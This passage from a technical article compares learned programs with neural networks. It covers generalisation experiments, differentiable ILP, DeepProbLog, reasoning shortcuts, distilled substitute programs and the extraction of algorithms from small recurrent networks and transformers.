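Most of the cautious networks in the table finished the new tracks, so the original failure was largely due to the reward. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that a program as fast as the original network would also crash on new tracks, if the search found one. Training the cautious networks was unreliable, however. The table leaves out those that never learned to finish a lap of their training track, which were 17 of 30 on G-Track-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg.

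**Grids.** In a set of tasks called Karel, a robot learns on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then works on a grid of 100 × 100. The programs could use only simple facts, such as whether the cell in front is clear, while one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same local facts as the programs, plus the robot's last action. A perfect score is 1, and each entry gives the score on small grids and then on the large one:

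| Task | Program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Escaping a maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Marking four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

When given the same information, the network did at least as well as the program on every task. A robot that sees only its neighbouring cells can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can instead learn to depend on details of the small grids it was trained on. Short programs avoid many such accidental patterns because they can use only a few inputs.

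In the parking task, a car had to leave a space between two others, and the gap was smaller in the test than in training. The programs succeeded from 26% of starting positions in training and 16% in the test. The networks' success rate fell much further, from 86% to 18%, but was still slightly higher than the programs' in the test. But two of the 30 programs succeeded from every starting position in the test, and none of the 15 networks did. Which method is better depends on whether the user wants the best average or the chance of a policy that always works.

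Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for the advantage of programs in tasks that need data structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as a list of places still to visit. Their example is a maze with few walls, where following a wall does not work. After 21 rounds, FunSearch wrote breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, and the algorithm solved mazes of every size tested. A network with a memory scored 0.09 out of 1 even on the small mazes it trained on.

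This example has its own fairness problem. Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells as it explores, which a robot in the maze could not do. It is also a textbook algorithm, so the language model inside FunSearch had almost certainly seen it in training, while the network had to learn from scratch. The result comes from a single run of FunSearch. A convincing test would give both learners the same access to the maze and use a task whose solution is not in any textbook.

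The dispute has narrowed the claim that programs generalise better. Restricting a learner to a few relevant inputs helps it generalise, and a program language imposes that restriction automatically, but being a program is not enough by itself to improve generalisation.

### Dependence on hand-built knowledge

In Karel, someone had to decide that the robot should know whether the cell in front of it is clear. The network failed without this information and succeeded with it, while the program had it from the start. Much of the apparent advantage of programs may come from well-chosen background knowledge, as it did when Shapiro divided a chess endgame into parts for ID3.

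Supplying background knowledge takes work. Hocquette and Cropper's tasks on the rules of games came with 64 relations on average, and a task to predict which chemicals cause cancer in rodents came with 24,745 facts for 239 training examples. Researchers also had to set a language bias for every task.

A neural network can start without such definitions and learn its own features, as the 1986 family-tree network did with generations and nationalities, but this takes more data and computing time. Language models may reduce the work of setting up a symbolic search. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) presents a method in which a language model sets the language bias and the MaxSynth algorithm then searches for rules. The search then depends on the language model, because it cannot find the correct rule if the model leaves out a relation that the rule needs.

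### Checking and correcting

The racing programs also show that a user can prove properties of a policy after training. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof that one program is smooth, which rules out sudden large changes in what the car does. The solver Z3 completed the proof in 0.49 seconds. The paper says that neural policies are harder to verify, but it gives no verification time for one, so it does not measure the difference.

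Correcting a program can be as simple as changing a number. One published racing program controls acceleration using a target engine speed, which is 0.44 in the simulator's units when the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer could make the car more cautious by lowering both numbers. To make the networks more cautious, Rajabpour and colleagues had to change the reward and train 45 new ones, of which only 17 learned to finish a lap.

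Parts of the racing program are less clear. It multiplies the latest error in engine speed by 3.97, the sum of recent errors by 0.01 and the latest change by 48.79. A control engineer will recognise the structure, but nobody could tell from reading the program why the last number is 48.79 rather than 40. The engineer would still have to test the car after any change to the program.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

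Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past crimes, once someone has prepared the columns well. The three-rule list that matched COMPAS is an example. Rudin therefore rejects as a myth the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for this kind of data.

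There is good reason to expect a short rule to predict about as well as a complex model on many tables. For example, whether someone will be arrested again depends largely on events that no column records, which limits every model's accuracy. A few columns may contain most of the available information, and a short rule can use those. Rudin adds that when data are this uncertain, many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can read.

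This argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a readable model exists. Finding one can still take a lot of computation, for the same reasons as in ILP. Most of Rudin's evidence concerns short rule lists, scoring systems and similar models, so it supports readable models in general more than it supports programs with recursion or invented predicates.

Outside tabular data, the evidence is mixed. Google's readable rule for assigning jobs to machines, described earlier, performed better than a neural network. On the two racing tracks used for training, the programs were 13% slower than the fastest networks on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. On ARC in 2024, programs and direct predictions together solved 57% of the puzzles, more than either did alone. Requiring a program for every answer would have lowered that to 38%.

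Nobody has shown that a program people can read from start to finish matches a large neural network on photographs, speech or open-ended text. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. These give the user a better explanation, but a neural network still determines which parts look alike. For tabular data, it therefore makes sense to try a readable model before giving up transparency. For raw images or speech, requiring a fully readable model would currently mean losing a great deal of accuracy.

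## Systems that combine programs and neural networks

A neural network for perception and a program for reasoning is the combination that advocates of inductive programming usually propose, but it is not the only one. A program can also be the product of gradient descent, a substitute for a trained network, or a description of the network's own mechanism. What someone learns by reading it depends on its role:

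| Kind of system | Where the program is | What reading it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Programs learned by gradient descent | It is the finished model | Everything the model does, if the weights have settled |
| Networks that perceive, programs that reason | Between the network's output and the final answer | How the system combines concepts, but not how it recognises them |
| Programs that stand in for a network | Beside the network | What the network usually answers |
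| Programs recovered from a network's mechanism | Hidden in the weights until someone extracts it | How the network computes, as far as the extraction is accurate |

### Programs learned by gradient descent

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but a rule is normally either in a program or not. Differentiable ILP (∂ILP) therefore gives candidate rules numerical weights that gradient descent can adjust. Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind introduced it in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*.

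Like ASPAL, ∂ILP first generates every clause that its templates allow. It defines each relation by two clauses, so the candidates are pairs of clauses. Each pair i has a weight w_i, which ∂ILP turns into a probability:

p_i = e^(w_i) / Σ_k e^(w_k)

Facts also have values between 0 and 1. ∂ILP replaces "and" with multiplication, and "there is some Z" with the largest value over all candidates for Z. If father(a,b) has the value 0.9 and father(b,d) has 0.8, the father-then-father clause gives grandparent(a,d) the value 0.72. ∂ILP applies all the candidate pairs, averages their conclusions using the probabilities, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. Back-propagation can then calculate how the loss depends on each weight.

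Suppose ∂ILP has only two candidate definitions of grandparent, a correct one with weight 1 and a wrong one with weight 0. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. For a positive example that only the correct definition covers, ∂ILP predicts 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the correct definition's weight rises to 5, the prediction becomes 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007. Gradient descent therefore shifts weight to the correct definition. After training, the user gets a list of all clauses with a probability above 0.1.

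Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks, with 200 random sets of starting weights for each. It found a correct program for every task, though not in every run. It learned the grandparent relation in 96.5% of runs, but learned the rule for numbers divisible by three, which needs recursion and two invented predicates, in only 10%. Failed runs got stuck at weights that no small change could improve, so a failed run is little evidence that no correct program exists. A user can repeat the training and keep the program with the lowest loss.

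∂ILP tolerates wrong labels because it minimises a loss instead of requiring a perfect fit. With 10% of the labels wrong, the reported error is zero to three decimal places on four of six tasks, although the paper's text gives the number as five. With 20% wrong, the mean squared error ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. The paper claims that ILP could not tolerate wrong labels. That was too strong even in 2017, because the scoring in the ILP system Aleph tolerates some errors. MaxSynth now handles noise without gradient descent.

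The main cost is memory, because ∂ILP stores what every pair of clauses implies about every possible fact. The paper estimates the storage as

2·n·t·c + 3·n·k·c numbers

where n is the number of possible facts, t the number of reasoning steps, k the number of objects and c the number of clause pairs. One of its small illustrations has four objects, two relations, three steps and 464 pairs, which comes to about 276,000 numbers. With 100 objects and everything else unchanged, it would be 2.8 billion. Evans and Grefenstette therefore allowed relations with at most two arguments and did not try the larger standard ILP datasets. Later systems use more compact forms, such as the 2022 system, mentioned earlier, that learns grandparent as a matrix.

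If the weights settle on one definition, the printed program is the whole model, and people can check and correct it like any other logic program. If two definitions end up with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both pass the threshold, and the printed program treats both as certain even though the trained model averaged them. The preference for short programs is weaker than in Popper, because the templates limit a program's size but the loss does not favor shorter programs. When ∂ILP learned "less than" for pairs of digit images, one run found the usual recursive definition, and another found a roundabout program that counts up from the left digit and checks whether it reaches the right one.

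### Networks that perceive and programs that reason

A network can also supply the facts for a program. *DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a language of that name, based on Prolog, in which a network's outputs enter a logic program as probabilities. Its best-known task is adding two handwritten digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account, gives the program as a single clause. With more descriptive variable names, it is

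```
addition(Left,Right,Sum) :- digit(Left,L), digit(Right,R), Sum is L+R.
```

Left and Right are images, and a neural network computes `digit` by giving each of the ten digits a probability. The training data contain only the sums. To find the probability of a sum y, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all readings c of the images x that the program maps to y:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x), over all readings c that give y

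Suppose the network gives the left image a probability of 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for an 8, and the right image 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 6. Only 3 and 5 add up to 8, so the probability of 8 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If 8 is the correct sum, gradient descent raises the probabilities of 3 and 5. The network learns to read digits this way without a label for any single digit. It learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly, which had to learn 100 combinations of digits instead of ten digits.

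Two numbers of N digits each have 10^(2N) possible readings, too many for a system to list when the numbers are long. *DeepProofLog* (2025), which still uses digit addition as a test, describes a method that works column by column, as people do on paper. Each column then involves only two digits and a carry, or 200 combinations.

In most uses of DeepProbLog, a person writes the rules, so the readable part is not an induced program. Abductive meta-interpretive learning, which Wang-Zhou Dai and Stephen Muggleton introduced in 2021, also learns the rules. It builds on *abduction*, reasoning backwards from an answer to facts that would explain it. If the correct sum is 8 and the network reads the digits as 3 and 6, the system looks for a similar reading that adds up to 8, such as 3 and 5, and trains the network on it. Dai and Muggleton combined this with Metagol's search for a program. Given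 lists of digit images and their totals, the system can learn both to read digits and to add up a list.

The Apperception Engine, by Richard Evans and colleagues, learns from an unlabelled sequence of observations. It searches for objects, a starting state and rules for how the state changes that together reproduce the sequence. It can then predict the next observation or fill in a missing one. For raw images, it includes a neural network with binary weights, so that a solver can find the weights and the rules together. This avoids gradient descent but restricts the system to small networks.

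Other systems use the rules only during training. One method, *semantic loss*, adds a penalty that grows as the network gives more probability to outputs that break the rules. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a network then makes its predictions without the rules. The rules therefore no longer guarantee anything about a new case. Someone who reads them learns what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the network does.

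### Right answers from wrong concepts

If a network computes `pedestrian` in the driving rule discussed earlier, a reader of the rule cannot tell which images the network will misclassify. A harder problem is that a network trained only on final answers may learn a concept that does not mean "pedestrian" at all.

Evans and Grefenstette found an early case of a system that gave right answers while misreading every digit. They trained ∂ILP on digit images to learn when one number is the predecessor of another, without telling it which digit each image showed. The system learned to read each digit n as 9 − n, and its program used the successor relation instead. For example, it read a 5 and a 4 as 4 and 5, and its answer was still right because 5 is the successor of 4.

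Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey its rules, but its concepts have the wrong meanings. Their smallest example has two training cases, images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four images fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. In this example, adding a training case with two images of a 4 and the sum 8 would force a network that reads all 4s alike to read them correctly.

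Further training on the same data does not help. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads every pair of digits with the sum 10 as 8 and 2. Its sums are all correct, so the loss is at its minimum and gradient descent does not change the weights.

The driving example in Marconato and colleagues' overview shows the possible harm. A car learns from dashcam images, and its rule is

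stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ red_light

A car should stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so a network that marks pedestrians as red lights drives just as well in training as one that tells them apart. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation it gives will cite a red light that isn't there. Suppose an engineer reuses the network in an emergency vehicle and adds a rule that the vehicle may proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When a person is in the road, the network detects only a red light, and the vehicle drives on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when `pedestrian` is true would not prevent this, because the proof doesn't cover whether the network sets `pedestrian` correctly.

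Reasoning shortcuts undermine the premise that a program's parts have familiar meanings. In ordinary ILP, a user who supplies the fact father(jake,alice) also fixes what "father" means. When a neural network supplies the facts, the programmer still chooses the name, but training determines what it means. A familiar name can then mislead readers more than a label such as p1, which they know they have to interpret. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that the difficulty of avoiding shortcuts casts doubt on how interpretable existing systems of this kind are.

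Users cannot detect a shortcut from the accuracy of the final answers, so they need another check. The most direct one is to label some of the concepts. In the example with two sums, labelling one 4 and one 3 would be enough, since the sums then determine the 5 and the 2. In a realistic task, someone would have to annotate many images, which is the work that training on final answers was meant to avoid. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) explores prototypes, which are typical examples of each concept that the network compares with new inputs.

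A user can also check the rules before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses answer set programming to decide whether a set of constraints allows only the intended meanings. If it allows others, a repair procedure adds constraints until only the intended meanings remain. The paper proves that the check is correct and that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For the driving rule, such a check would show that swapping `pedestrian` and `red_light` changes nothing, but not whether a particular network had swapped them.

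### Programs that stand in for a trained network

In the next group, the network still makes the decisions and a separate program describes them. LIME-Aleph, which Johannes Rabold and colleagues at Bamberg introduced in 2018, does this for one image at a time. It uses LIME to find the parts of the image that matter to the classification and lists the relations between them. It then changes those relations, records how the network classifies each altered version, and uses Aleph to learn a rule that separates the accepted versions from the rejected ones. For a picture of a tower, the rule can state that the windows are above one another.

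Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, looked for one rule to describe a network's behaviour on all images. They fine-tuned three image networks to distinguish normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Then they trained small detectors to find each facial feature in the network's internal activity. This step is called *concept analysis*, and it needed several hundred images on which the features were already marked. From the detected positions, a program worked out which features were above or to the left of others. Aleph learned from 100 images, chosen because the network was least certain about them. For the network VGG16 it returned

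```
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).
```

An image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and something else above the nose. The researchers compared each rule with its network on 1,998 test images:

| Network | Fidelity of the rule | Images on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
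| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt | 99.75% | 5 |

These figures are weak evidence that the rules describe how the networks work. All three networks were more than 99% accurate, so any rule that described the faces correctly would have agreed with them on nearly every image, even if the networks worked in a completely different way. Aleph returned the same rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt, which have different designs. The rule would also accept a face with one eye, but the test images did not show whether the networks would. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the networks relied on eyes, nose and mouth, and that the explanations still need to be tested with people.

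Fidelity on realistic tasks may well be lower. If a substitute has 95% fidelity on 2,000 cases, it disagrees with the network on 100 of them, and the program doesn't show which ones. Those cases may be scattered at random or all belong to one group of people. If the network classifies 95% of patients as healthy, a program that always outputs "healthy" has 95% fidelity but explains none of the cases where the network detects illness. Even where the program and the network agree, they may reach the same output in different ways, as with the FlashFill program that counted slashes.

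Disagreements between a program and the network it imitates can also accumulate. Researchers often train a neural network to control a car or a robot and then search for a program that imitates it, which they call *distillation*. A program that picks the network's action 95% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 0.6% chance of matching it for 100 steps in a row. One different action can also take the car to a position the network never reached, where the program has no example to follow. A common remedy is to let the program drive, record what the network would have done in each situation, and search again with those examples added. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the racing results in the previous section, alternates between using a neural component to improve on the current program and searching for a new program that imitates the improved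 policy.

After distillation, the user can discard the network and use the program to make decisions. The program is then the whole model, so people can check and correct it directly, and how well it performs matters more than how closely it matches the network. AI-Interpret's flowcharts, which helped people plan better in the trials described earlier, are useful whether or not they match the original strategy exactly. If the network keeps making the decisions, the program may still be short and use familiar terms, but editing it does not change the network, and a proof about it may not hold for the network.

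### Programs recovered from a network's own mechanism

Some researchers try to extract the algorithm from a network itself, rather than build a substitute that reproduces its answers. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, which does this automatically for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a list one item at a time and keeps a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that serves as its memory.

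MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and examines the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, so MIPS treats each cluster as a pair of bits and builds a table showing how the bits change with each input. Finally it searches for the shortest formulas that fit the table. The result was

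```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

where c and d are the next binary digits of the two numbers and ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable a is the output digit and b is the carry, so the network had learned the method that children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

The simplification makes the programs much easier to understand. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, MIPS can produce a program that stores five numbers and adds them. Without the simplification, it produced a program that matched the network's behaviour just as exactly, but its five interacting variables and unexplained constants, such as 198 and 483, made the method hard to see.

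MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of them on lists of 10 or 20 items. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Newer language models would probably do much better, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. MIPS's 52% success rate also excludes every task that the recurrent networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS often failed when a network stored information as continuous quantities, as in finding the most frequent number, because such states do not form clusters. It also tries every way of matching clusters to bits, and the number of ways grows from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

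Two studies from 2026 extend this work to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, redesigned the transformer so that code would be easier to extract. Each of its attention components copies a single value from one place to another, and each of its small calculating units normally has two inputs. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each unit. On a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplified to

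y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express. They describe the design as deliberately trading expressive power for interpretability, since a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

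In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated ordinary small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that an exact translation exists if a simpler formula can replace one of the transformer's standard operations. An exact translation can still be too long to read. The one for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed every part that had little effect on the output, which left a three-line program that calculates each character's share of the text and picks the largest.

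They counted an extraction as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network, at every position, on at least 90% of inputs. The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 symbols, and the researchers also tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| Kind of task | Networks that coped with longer inputs | Programs extracted from them | Networks that did not cope | Programs extracted from them |
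|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

One of the programs checks whether brackets are correctly nested, to a depth of at most four. It calculates the shares of opening and closing brackets in the text so far, much like the circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model. That circuit fails on long inputs, but the program avoids this by comparing the bracket shares with the share of the marker at the start of the text, which shrinks at the same rate as the text grows.

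The table suggests that networks which generalise to longer inputs often do so because they contain a short program. However, only six networks failed to generalise, and extraction can fail for technical reasons even when a network contains a short program. The 90% threshold also allows a program to differ from its network on one input in ten, so a successfully extracted program may not fully describe the network.

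When an extracted program matches its network exactly, as MIPS's program for binary addition does, it has the main advantages of an induced program. People can read it, prove things about it and run it in place of the network. Its variables still have no meaningful names, and someone had to recognise b as the carry. These results weaken the premise that neural networks cannot offer such advantages, but only for small networks trained on a single well-defined task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that one might contain short programs for particular tasks, and leave that to future work.
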